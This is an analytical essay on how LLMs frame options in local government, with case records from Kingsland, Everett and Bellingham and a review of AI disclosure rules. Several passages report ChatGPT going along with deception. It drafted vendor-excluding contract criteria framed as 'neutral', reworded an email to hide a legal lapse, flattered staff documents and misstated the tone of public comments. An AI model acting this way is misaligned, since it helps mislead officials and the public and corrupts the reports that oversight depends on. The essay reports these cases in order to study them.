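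AI can also bring in views that staff would otherwise never see. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to find themes in about 5.5 million Reddit posts and 1,058 interviews on the economic effects of AI. They found many of the same themes as authoritative policy reports, as well as further concerns specific to particular communities. A planner with one afternoon to review a thousand letters might read only the first fifty, so even an imperfect AI summary could preserve more minority views.

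### Copying before LLMs

Towns also drew on shared texts to write their policies before LLMs. In the 1920s, the US Department of Commerce published a model zoning law, and most states used it to give their cities zoning powers. Towns have long adopted model building codes and borrowed ordinances from their neighbours.

Local governments now also copy their rules on AI. Coates' Canons' *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, reports that a number of state and local AI policies contain substantially similar terms, some of them impractical or illogical. The post also describes asking ChatGPT to draft a policy for a North Carolina local government. The draft had 28 sections and included ChatGPT's own choices about which uses of AI to prohibit and how risky each one was. Copying from another town or from a model can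 bring in decisions that nobody local has made.

A planner who copies a neighbouring town's ordinance knows where it came from and can call to ask how it worked. An LLM's draft usually comes without a known source, and two towns may not realise they received the same one. But an LLM can adapt a text to local facts in seconds.

Public comments have a similar history. A 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many of them from campaigns that gave supporters a text to submit. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before comparing people with models, so their human baseline is more varied than the comments an agency receives.

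A fair test of convergence in staff reports would follow the design of the petition study. Researchers could collect reports from before and after some towns adopted an LLM, collect reports from the same periods in towns that did not, and count the distinct options in each set. Without the second group, they might blame the LLM for a planning trend that was spreading anyway.

### Opinions and the "Habermas Machine"

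There is very little evidence on whether ordinary AI writing help makes people's opinions converge. The experiments with slanted assistants mostly measured how far opinions shifted on average, not how widely they varied. Sourati and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' common patterns and then write the text that trains later models. But they list the long-term effects on thinking as an open question. Grimmett, writing for the University of Southern California, describes the version of their paper that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in March 2026 as an opinion paper.

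A system designed to find common ground offers a clearer case of converging opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested what they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

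The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Group members' views were often closer together afterwards. The researchers analyzed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

This differs from an unrequested compromise in a staff report because the participants had asked for a shared statement and the system worked from their own opinions. In the station town, such a system would start with what the five councillors wrote, and the member who wants to keep the limit at 2 storeys could object before the next draft. An LLM that writes a staff report from the facts alone doesn't have the councillors' opinions to work from, and the councillors may never learn that it chose the compromise.

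Consent doesn't remove every risk. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI systems for public discussion may push people toward premature agreement or reduce different views to a false consensus. A statement can also win support by being vague. All five councillors might approve "new homes that respect the character of the area" without settling how many storeys the homes should have.

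## Records from city halls: how officials have used AI

AI use is now common in public offices. More than 40 percent of US public-sector employees used tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for work in 2025, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Gallup figures cited in Steven Hsieh's investigation for Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The Herald's editorial *Keep a mindful eye on government use of AI chatbots* cites a survey by the consultancy EY of people who make IT decisions for American state and local governments. About 45 percent of those governments reported using AI, and 39 percent reported using chatbots routinely.

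In Britain, Fenning reviewed 101 case studies and consulted 35 people from 22 organisations for *AI in Local Government* (2026). The most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation. Case studies are a skewed source because councils tend to publish them about projects they are proud of. A planner who asks ChatGPT for three options for a site is unlikely to write a case study about it. Fenning also warns that staff may adopt tools their council has not approved.

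These figures count users and tools, and do not separate help with wording from help with analysis. The EY survey may also miss some use, since IT directors may not know what colleagues do on free accounts.

A researcher needs the chatbot transcripts to learn who chose the problem and the options, but few governments release them. Hsieh sent more than 120 local governments more than 150 requests for transcripts connected with writing laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege. Many were still searching when Hsieh's article appeared, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, handed over everything in his account.

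### Kingsland's data centre ordinance

Kingsland has about 20,000 residents and a small staff, so Spell often does work that an in-house lawyer or grant writer would do in a larger city. The export from his free ChatGPT account covers 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026.

In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for such buildings. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia" and had a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent.

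News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) describes the ordinance the council adopted, which sorted data centres by size and allowed major ones only in industrial zones, with a special permit. Major centres had to be 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases, and use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. The ordinance also limited noise and generator testing.

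The county, the model and the city manager each contributed something different.

| Contributor | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| DeKalb County | The approach of allowing data centres under conditions, and a text to start from |
| ChatGPT | Most of the wording, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the generator rules |
| Lee Spell | The decision to have an ordinance, the choice of DeKalb's text and the submission to the council |

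The middle row is the hardest to interpret. A model that rewrites a noise limit produces the wording but may copy the number from the source. Transformer's finding that ChatGPT wrote most of the document is therefore stronger evidence about the wording than about the policy.

People had chosen the ordinance's middle course between banning data centres and leaving them unregulated before ChatGPT received the text. On the web page *Data Center Text Amendment*, DeKalb County's planners describe looking for "a balance between economic development and the welfare of the community". They had relied on information from the utility Georgia Power, a regional planning body, data centre developers and the public, according to a county staff report (DeKalb County, 2025).

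Many people in DeKalb were not ready to accept that balance. According to the staff report, two of the county's five community councils recommended denying the proposal in August 2025, and the other three wanted to defer it. In October, one recommended approval and four wanted a deferral. The planning commission backed the proposal in November, though the planning staff recommended waiting.

A rewritten ordinance does not include this history, and neither would one copied by hand. Anyone can look up DeKalb's staff report, but a council member who reads only the new text has no reason to suspect that four out of five community councils had wanted more time.

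Council members did not know about ChatGPT's part either. Spell had officially submitted the ordinance, and before the vote one member said, "I don't know who put it together," and praised the work. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the AI Governance Institute's summary of the investigation, reports that nobody told the council about the AI authorship before its votes.

### What review missed

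Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text unedited if it meets the city's needs. Using a sound clause unedited is reasonable even if a machine wrote it, but how much the human review helps depends on how good it is.

Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) identifies a plain error in Kingsland's ordinance, which assigned data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and "heavy industrial" zones even though Kingsland has no heavy industrial district. DeKalb does, so the phrase was probably left over from the original. The ordinance also let the city manager waive the closed-loop cooling requirement, which gave one official considerable control over how much water a data centre could use.

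Some of Spell's sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council agenda. Short sessions are limited evidence of careless review, because people can check a document after closing the chat. The nonexistent district is better evidence, because anyone comparing the draft with the city's zoning code would have noticed it.

The most serious mistake was that Kingsland held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. His December prompt asked for the ordinance's text but not for the steps to adopt it. In April, Spell learned of the missing hearing at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while drafting a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to reword a passage so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law.

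### How the debate reopened

Eleven days after the council's vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The commander of a nearby naval submarine base asked the mayor to postpone the request, citing the area's water and electricity supplies. The Current's *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (2026) reports that Tovey withdrew the request on 4 May, hours before the planning board was due to consider it.

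The city apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. Spell recommended a moratorium on data centres, and the surrounding county adopted a six-month moratorium for land outside the cities, according to The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance, as Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

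In March, members had voted on one proposal, much as in the setter model. It covered where and how companies could build data centres, which assumed that they could build some. A pause reached the agenda only after the ordinance had passed and people outside city hall had objected. The debate did change, but the objections were about the missing hearing, the water and the rezoning. Hsieh's article about ChatGPT came out more than six months later.

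Without the model, Spell might have copied DeKalb's rules by hand, with the same result. Or he might have run out of time, and the city would have had no data centre rules when Tovey's application arrived. Residents who feared the project could well have preferred the flawed ordinance to having no rules.

### Fees in a water ordinance

Another Kingsland ordinance is better evidence of what a model can add at its own suggestion. It covered backflow, which is water running from a customer's pipes back into the public supply. Raw Story reports that ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell replied "yes" each time, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

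The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the package should have been a one-time charge. According to Downing, the superintendent did not recognise another fee in the package.

In this case, a model offered a suggestion the official had not asked for, and it became part of an adopted rule that costs people money. Each offer was small and sensible, and accepting it took one word. But the fees were an error about local practice and had nothing to do with compromise. A single package is also not enough to establish that ChatGPT habitually proposes annual fees.

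### Everett and Bellingham

*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) is a report for public broadcasters in Washington State. Sanford requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities, and Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully. The thousands of pages are mostly about routine tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. None of the AI-assisted documents Sanford reviewed included a disclosure of AI use.

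These logs contain no chats by elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford she had used both ChatGPT and Claude in her role. She had not been logged in, so her chats were not saved.

Some employees asked for help with the framework of a policy as well as its wording. One uploaded Everett's draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. Another asked where to put the city's light-rail station. Sanford's companion article, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025), reports that ChatGPT gave three options: along Colby Avenue, near the Everett Mall or near Everett Station. Sanford cautions that staff may only have been testing the model, and does not connect the list to any decision. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, said she would not trust a computer with such a choice.

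Everett staff chose to examine racial disparities in housing for the city's comprehensive plan, which guides development to 2044, and asked ChatGPT to help with the analysis. It repeatedly got the percentages wrong, and an employee repeatedly corrected it. The council then approved updates to the plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output and analysis. Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published plan, so review worked better here than in Kingsland.

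Franklin was not worried about the use of AI, because so many people oversee the plan. Their oversight protects well against wrong figures but less well against uneven emphasis.

Everett also used ChatGPT to find themes in public comments on the plan. The model grouped 29 comments under high growth and summarized them as expressing "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The employee read the comments and found that their overall tone favoured more housing and higher density. If the summary had gone to the council unchanged, members could have moved toward a more cautious option, believing that residents wanted slower growth.

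ChatGPT thanked the employee and promised a new analysis. That response doesn't show who was right, since a sycophantic model might have agreed just as quickly with an employee who was mistaken. The employee had the advantage of having read the comments, which is easy with 29 but would be much harder with 2,900.

In another case, an Everett employee applying for $7 million in federal housing money had ChatGPT write more than 20 letters of support for officials and organisations to sign. The application included 23 distinct letters, nearly all identical to ChatGPT's drafts. Staff have long drafted letters for their allies, and the signatories may have agreed with everything they signed, but a federal reader would reasonably take 23 differently worded letters as a sign that 23 people had thought about the project.

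### Contract criteria in Bellingham

In another case from the logs, AI shaped the criteria for a decision. In early 2025, Bellingham needed new utility billing software. After demonstrations by several companies, an employee wrote that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference". The purchasing manager still required open bidding, so the employee used ChatGPT to help draft the request for proposals.

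KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that a Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity. Two of the five requirements ChatGPT generated went into the final document word for word. The employee then asked it to tailor another requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT produced a rule against relying on a third party's platform, with a note that this kept "the language neutral".

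Thirteen companies applied. The selection committee gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin 190, and the city signed with VertexOne, whose bid was about $1 million higher than Origin's.

The effect of the AI-written criteria is uncertain. At least 16 of the 350 requirements, or about 5 percent, matched ChatGPT's output exactly, but a single requirement can rule out a bidder. Yet Origin finished second despite the rule meant to exclude it, and VertexOne might have won under fair criteria anyway, because staff already preferred it.

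Other committee members may not have known the purpose of the document they were using to score bids. The employee had also used ChatGPT to help write the message that sent them the document and asked for "essential feedback rather than minor revisions". The city opened an independent investigation after the reporters' inquiries. Lund called the allegations very serious, but said there was more context than was apparent at first. KNKX did not name the employee, and the city had not found them responsible for any wrongdoing when the story appeared.

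The employee asked for a slant, so the model did not introduce it by default. This fits the audits in which models usually wrote for whichever side the prompt favoured. Tone can also be a misleading guide to balance, because a requirement that every bidder can read as neutral technical language may have been written against one of them.

### Wellington's staffing report

In November 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Wellington City Council in New Zealand that found 330 excess staff. The union PSA put that at nearly one in five employees. The report cost $435,000, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025).

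It later emerged that Deloitte had counted some current employees twice, by including them among vacant roles, and had used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower public spending. In a radio interview in September 2026, the city's mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written large chunks of the report (IT Brief New Zealand, *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI*, 2026).

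This remains an allegation. The errors do not prove it, because people also count things twice and use old data. People were quicker to suspect AI use after 2025, when Deloitte's Australian firm acknowledged using an AI model for a different report, which contained invented references, and partly refunded the Australian government.

Even if the mayor is right, AI may have written the paragraphs without choosing the framework, which was to judge Wellington's staffing by comparing it with other councils. The PSA objected that many of those councils do not provide social housing or city safety programmes, and that 22,000 extra people come into Wellington every day for work. These objections are to the comparison itself and would apply equally if a consultant had written the report without AI.

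The council's response was cautious from the start. The union noted that the chief executive had acknowledged that some recommendations conflicted with what the community wanted, and RNZ reported that the council was concentrating on managing vacancies. Little had cited other parts of the report, on poorly managed contracts, to argue that the organisation needed to change. The figure of 330 could still have influenced the debate by making a cut of only 150 jobs look moderate, an impression that would rest on an error if the figure came from double-counting.

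### Porto Alegre and Fulton County

Transformer describes a 2023 ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as one of the first known to be written by AI. The Associated Press reported at the time that a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Rosário presented it to the other 35 council members without telling them that ChatGPT had written it, and they approved it unanimously. He said the proposal would not have come to a vote if he had told them.

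Rosário chose both the problem and the remedy. Press accounts credited the model with extending the remedy by giving the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter and exempting the owner from water bills if the city missed the deadline. These additions made the proposal bolder than his request rather than moving it toward the middle. The public debate came after the vote and was much more about whether a chatbot should write laws than about water meters.

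Two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, Dana Barrett and Marvin Arrington Jr., clashed over AI in the days before a September 2026 meeting, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). A commissioner had said that AI tools drafted some of the agenda items, fully or in part. Knowing this in advance could lead commissioners to read an item more closely, or give them a reason to reject a good proposal because of how its sponsor wrote it.

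### Looking for a balanced default

None of these cases shows an LLM's preference for balance changing a decision, but that is weak evidence that it never happens. If such a preference altered one local decision in twenty, the chance of finding no example in five randomly chosen decisions would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

The known cases are also far from a random sample. They come from officials who kept their logs and governments that released them, and reporters then picked out the striking parts. A nonexistent zoning district makes a good story, but a planner who accepts 6 storeys because the model presented it as the middle option has made no visible mistake and may never appear in the news.

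In the Washington logs, an Everett employee asked ChatGPT to analyse a proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood. The response described the policy as "thoughtfully designed to balance the need for affordable housing" with the local economy. This could reflect a preference for balance or simply flattery, since responses about other city documents called them "excellent" and "impressively broad and forward-looking". An employee could test this by submitting a deliberately one-sided version of the policy. Flattery would probably lead ChatGPT to call it bold, while a preference for balance would lead to suggestions for softening it.

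The other passage is in Bellingham's draft policy on AI. An IT employee had asked ChatGPT for an example of an AI policy for a city government, and seven of the draft's ten guiding principles appear partly copied from its output. One line, taken almost verbatim, encourages the use of AI to improve services "while maintaining transparency, accountability, and respect" for residents' rights. The line endorses AI and reassures its critics, though the employee had not asked for any particular position. It was still in the draft that the city sent to its unions.

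Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, said that staff had vetted the output and gone back and forth with the model. The city might have reached the same position without the model, since Spokane and Seattle had already adopted AI policies with similar core principles.

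## Disclosure: what the rules require and whether it works

Kingsland's council passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written most of it, and none of the AI-assisted documents that Sanford reviewed in Washington State disclosed the use of AI. Several governments now have disclosure rules, but most apply to AI-generated text or images. If a planner asks an LLM for three building heights and then writes the station report unaided, a rule about AI-generated text would not apply, even though the council's options came from the model.

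### The EU rule and its exception

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty extends to public authorities and falls on the organisation, not on the employee who used the AI.

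The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, as the law firm COBALT points out, not the start of Article 50. The only exception was that companies with AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The rule would cover a station report published on a European council's website. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) counts local politics and public administration as matters of public interest. One of its examples is an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Text on an organisation's internal network does not count as published, so earlier drafts of the report would be exempt.

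But most council reports will probably need no label, because the law exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's standard, a person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or giving cursory approval is not enough, and the exemption lapses if staff have AI make substantive changes after the review.

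Suppose a planner has an LLM write the whole station report, including its options of 2, 3 and 4 storeys. The planner checks the rents, the number of homes per storey and the age of the neighbouring houses, and finds them all correct. The planning department takes responsibility for the report and gives its contact details. The town then has no duty to tell anyone that a model wrote the report or chose the heights. The planner has reviewed everything in the report, but readers may most need to know about the 5-storey option it omits.

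There is a reasonable case for the exception, since it gives councils a reason to review AI text properly and leaves a named department answerable for the result. Residents would also soon stop noticing labels if every document involving AI carried one. But the exception is based on the assumption that an official who approves a report has made the choices in it. That is doubtful, because the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited AI paragraphs.

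Machine-readable marks only partly fill this gap. Companies must add them whether or not an official later reviews the text, so a resident could run a published report through a detection tool. But according to the code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June, current techniques cannot reliably watermark text shorter than about 200 tokens. A list of three building heights is far shorter than that, and if a planner retypes it, no mark remains.

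The code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law. For text that needs a label, it prescribes a visible "AI" sign, for example near the headline. It encourages signatories to say whether AI generated or modified the text and what the AI changed, and it lets them label only the affected part. According to the code, the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Even a signatory that follows every suggestion would not have to say who proposed the options.

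### Registers of tools and state laws

Britain's algorithmic transparency records describe tools rather than the documents produced with them. Central government departments must publish a record for certain tools that influence decisions or deal directly with the public, while local councils can do so voluntarily. One record covers Redbox, an in-house chatbot that could summarise documents for civil servants. According to AlgorithmWatch, Redbox had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, before the government began winding it down that autumn. Readers cannot learn from the record whether Redbox supplied the options in a particular report.

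California's 2024 law SB 896 applies to state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits. The agencies must state in these messages that AI generated them and explain how to reach a human employee. The law does not apply to city councils or to the framework of a policy analysis.

California has a more demanding rule for police reports. According to Jennifer McGrath's *California Municipal AI Usage Policies*, SB 524 requires official police reports written fully or partly with AI to include a disclosure and a signature. The agency must also keep the first draft and an audit trail. A similar rule for staff reports would be useful because comparing the first draft with the final version would show which of the model's options staff kept and which they removed.

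### City policies

Eureka, a small city in northern California, has an unusually good disclosure rule. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* requires staff to indicate when AI has contributed significantly to their work. It lists three kinds of contribution that count: original content, "structure or framework", and research and analysis, including AI summaries. Help with tone, grammar or formatting does not count. A planner who took only the three heights from a model would therefore have to disclose that.

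The council first approved the policy in March 2026, on condition that it revisit the policy by late April. The Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site, reports that members then adopted a revised version 5–0. At that meeting, a member asked how the city would decide what counts as significant. Finance Director Lane Millar admitted that this left a lot of discretion, and gave the example of a strategic plan whose chapters came from ChatGPT. Millar gave a good plain description of framing in saying that, even if staff wrote all the details, the model "did dictate essentially what you would be focused on".

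The policy does not specify who should receive the disclosure. In *Eureka Talks AI—So We Had AI Cover the Meeting, Too*, Mintz quotes Millar as saying at the March meeting that employees should "let the reader know or let your boss know". If telling the boss is enough, the council and the public may never learn that AI was used. The policy may also discourage disclosure, because it says staff should use AI only for gathering information or fine-tuning wording. An employee who had a model propose the structure of a report might hesitate to disclose it, for fear of admitting to a forbidden use.

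Enforcement is also difficult. Millar warned the council that it could be hard to keep employees from using these tools, some of which are built into software the city already owns. Mintz also reports that the city manager acknowledged the use of ChatGPT in writing a resolution the council had approved earlier in the year, before the city had a policy.

Other cities focus on content. Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires disclosure for public-facing or sensitive work, including summaries of public input and contributions to documents that affect regulation. Staff must name the tool and its version and note that city staff reviewed the content. A set of options proposed by AI could fall under this rule, but the sample credit line mentions only text that a tool "generated/summarized", so staff might not think to disclose the options. The sample notice from Santa Cruz, California, states that AI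 "contributed to the development of this document" and names the product, but not what the product did.

Atlanta's resolution of June 2026 is about images. Abusaid (2026), in *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence*, reports that the council called on the city to prioritise "human-created visual media" after a council member noticed strange body parts and backgrounds in images on the city's social media pages. The resolution doesn't cover the framework or wording of policy reports, though the council also adopted separate recommendations from the city's AI commission. The images may have prompted a resolution because visual errors, such as a hand with the wrong number of fingers, are easier to notice than an option missing from a report.

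Cortez (2026), in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*, reports that councillors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance in November that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions. The first ban concerns generated text and the second concerns who decides, so neither would apply to a planner who asks a model for options and leaves the decision to the council.

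### Asking for the prompts

Where no rule requires disclosure, outsiders can ask for the prompts under freedom-of-information laws. Such requests produced the chat logs from Kingsland, Everett and Bellingham. The logs include information that no disclosure label would, such as the purpose of Bellingham's neutral-sounding contract requirement.

Prompts can reveal a frame that the user did not intend. In one of the seven questions that *New Scientist* obtained from his ChatGPT account, Peter Kyle asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The question presupposes that adoption is slow, and its wording implies that this is a problem. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that such premises shift a model's answers more than loaded words do. A reader who saw only a briefing based on the answer could easily miss that the premise came from the minister.

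Requests about national leaders' chatbot use have mostly failed. AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts that Germany's chancellor, digital minister and research minister had entered in their official capacities. The digital ministry denied that Karsten Wildberger had used chatbots as minister, but he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he usually goes through four or five rounds of prompting, especially with Claude, to structure his thoughts. The research ministry replied similarly, and the chancellery's answer was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its findings. The group had also found no comparable success among earlier German and Swiss requests in public collections.

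Both statements could be literally true if the ministry treats thinking as private and only the resulting documents as official. AlgorithmWatch finds that distinction hard to accept because how a digital minister structures a problem affects what the ministry does. A city could avoid this dispute by defining official prompts by subject. A planner's prompt about the station would then belong in the station file, whichever account or device the planner used.

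Requests also depend on records that may not exist. Bellingham's mayor had not been logged in, so the city had no record of her chats to release. Eureka tells its staff to treat prompts as subject to the state's public records law. That should make them more careful about what they type, but it does not guarantee that anyone saves the chats. Even a complete transcript can lack the hidden instructions that a software company added. And the records usually arrive only after the vote, when members can no longer amend the proposal.

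### What labels do to readers

Supporters of labels hope that readers who know AI was used will read more critically. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

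The messages shifted participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it, even though nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. The result was similar across political parties, ages and levels of education.

This is good evidence about a short message that argues for a policy, but weaker evidence about labels in general, because the word "expert" may have reassured readers who would have distrusted a plain AI label. *Label Over Logic?*, the experiment on fallacies in news comments, found that labels naming a human or an AI author did affect people's judgements. A label that leaves persuasion unchanged has not necessarily failed, because readers should accept a sound argument for 8 storeys whoever wrote it. Readers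 need help noticing the arguments and options that the text omits, and Gallegos and colleagues did not measure whether labels provide it.

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In each, people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who did not. Students' trust in a professor fell by about 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20 percent. Participants seemed to see using AI as less legitimate, as if the person had not done the job properly. Trust still fell when the disclosure used gentler wording and when a rule required it.

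Council members might react differently because they know their staff and can ask the planner questions at the meeting. More people use AI at work each year, so using it may come to seem as ordinary as using a spreadsheet. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people with favourable attitudes to technology.

The closest experiments to government writing involve letters rather than reports. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested how people respond to AI-written correspondence from legislators in *Can AI Communication Tools Increase Legislative Responsiveness and Trust in Democratic Institutions?* (2023). People could respond better to letters written by AI under human oversight than to the generic automatic replies that many offices send, but poor AI letters could damage their confidence in the legislator. Unlike a staff report, a letter to a constituent doesn't present a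 set of options, so these results are only weak evidence on whether a label helps anyone question such a report.

The findings of Gallegos and of Schilke and their colleagues together suggest that a planner who labels the station report may lose some of the council's trust, while the report's argument for 8 storeys remains just as persuasive. The label would then hurt the planner without protecting the council, which would give officials a reason not to disclose. This remains a hypothesis about staff reports because it combines two separate sets of experiments with different tasks and measures.

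The incentive depends on the risk of getting caught. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. Let d be the trust that a planner loses by disclosing, e the trust lost through exposure, and p the probability of exposure. A planner who cares only about keeping trust will disclose if

d < p × e

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, disclosing preserves more trust only when p, the chance of exposure, is above one half. Only one official gave Transformer everything in his account, so the chance is probably far lower for most planners. Many officials will still disclose because it is honest or because the city requires it. They may then look less trustworthy than colleagues who use AI just as much and say nothing.

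A city can change this calculation by keeping prompts and checking a few reports at random, which raises p. It may also be able to lower d by giving readers something useful to check. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2023), an American experiment on news articles, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that people trusted articles less when the articles were labeled as AI-generated, even though they did not rate them as less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources largely offset the loss of trust. If the same is true of staff reports, a detailed disclosure might reduce trust in staff less than a bare one.

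### Three notices for the station report

Suppose that the station town's planning staff used ChatGPT for the report on housing cost, which compares limits of 2, 6 and 10 storeys and recommends 6. The shortest possible notice would be:

> AI was used in preparing this report.

The notice does not identify the tool, the task or the person who used it, so a councillor can do little with it beyond asking a question at the meeting. A councillor who distrusts AI might discount the whole report, including the traffic count that an engineer made by hand. Another might ignore the notice because every report carries it.

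A more informative notice would list the sections that AI drafted:

> ChatGPT drafted the background and the comparison of options. Planning staff wrote the recommendation and checked all the figures.

With this notice, members know where to look for invented facts or uneven emphasis. They could measure how much space the comparison gives to rents and to sunlight, or ask which staff member checked the number of homes. But the notice could mislead them about who set the framework. "Staff wrote the recommendation" suggests that staff made the important decision, when ChatGPT might have proposed all three heights and left staff to choose the middle one. If ChatGPT had proposed the heights in conversation and staff had drafted every section, this type of notice would disclose no AI use.

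A third notice would explain where the problem definition and the options came from:

> The planning director defined the problem as a lack of affordable homes near the station, and we gave ChatGPT that definition. It proposed limits of 4, 6 and 10 storeys and a public purchase of the vacant lots. We added the current limit of 2 storeys. We rejected the 4-storey limit because a developer told us it would not be profitable, and the purchase because this year's budget has no money for it. The city clerk keeps the prompts and the first draft in the station file.

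Members can read this in less than a minute, then ask the developer for the calculation behind the claim about 4 storeys or ask another builder for a second opinion. A member who favours public housing learns that the purchase was an option and can propose it for next year's budget. The preservation group can object that the prompt defined the problem as housing cost alone, and a resident can read the file to see whether staff tried another definition.

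The notice also shows that nobody considered 5 storeys. Without the notice, members might assume from the list of options that staff had studied that height and rejected it. Once they know otherwise, a member can propose 5 storeys, which would beat the recommended 6 by three votes to two under the preferences assumed earlier.

Even so, readers have to trust the planner to describe the process honestly, unless someone compares the notice with the prompts. A planner may also misremember which ideas came first. And if the model's suggestions narrowed the discussion early, a list of rejected options cannot include the ideas that nobody thought of as a result.

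### AlgorithmWatch's guidelines and its own note

A procedure that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2026 addresses some of these problems. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh ask officials to treat a chatbot's output as a first draft that reflects choices the officials did not make, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The procedure applies whenever a chatbot could affect the goal, which interests count most, the explanation of causes, the options or the justification for a recommendation. Copying figures from documents into a table would normally be exempt.

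One person, the owner, is responsible for how the team uses the chatbot, and another checks the work. The owner varies the prompts, consults people and sources outside the chatbot, and keeps a short record that answers three questions:

1. Which ideas or text came from the chatbot, and which parts of the work did they affect?
2. What did the team accept, and what did it treat with scepticism?
3. Did the team consider other plausible framings or options, and how?

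If the record does not satisfy the checker, the owner has to challenge the chatbot's answers again. The team also meets occasionally to compare records from several reports. This could reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single report, such as a model repeatedly recommending the middle height.

Helming and Marsh illustrate the procedure with an invented story about a transport official, Alex, who is drafting a brief on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, Alex lists the main stakeholders, their interests and some possible trade-offs, and sends the list to a manager. Ideas added later can then be identified, though they could have come from a colleague or a book rather than the chatbot. The list also preserves what Alex thought beforehand, which partly addresses the problem of the model crowding out ideas. The manager still concludes that the chatbot may have had too much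 influence on the shortlist, and plans to ask a group of experts for their own proposals before showing them Alex's.

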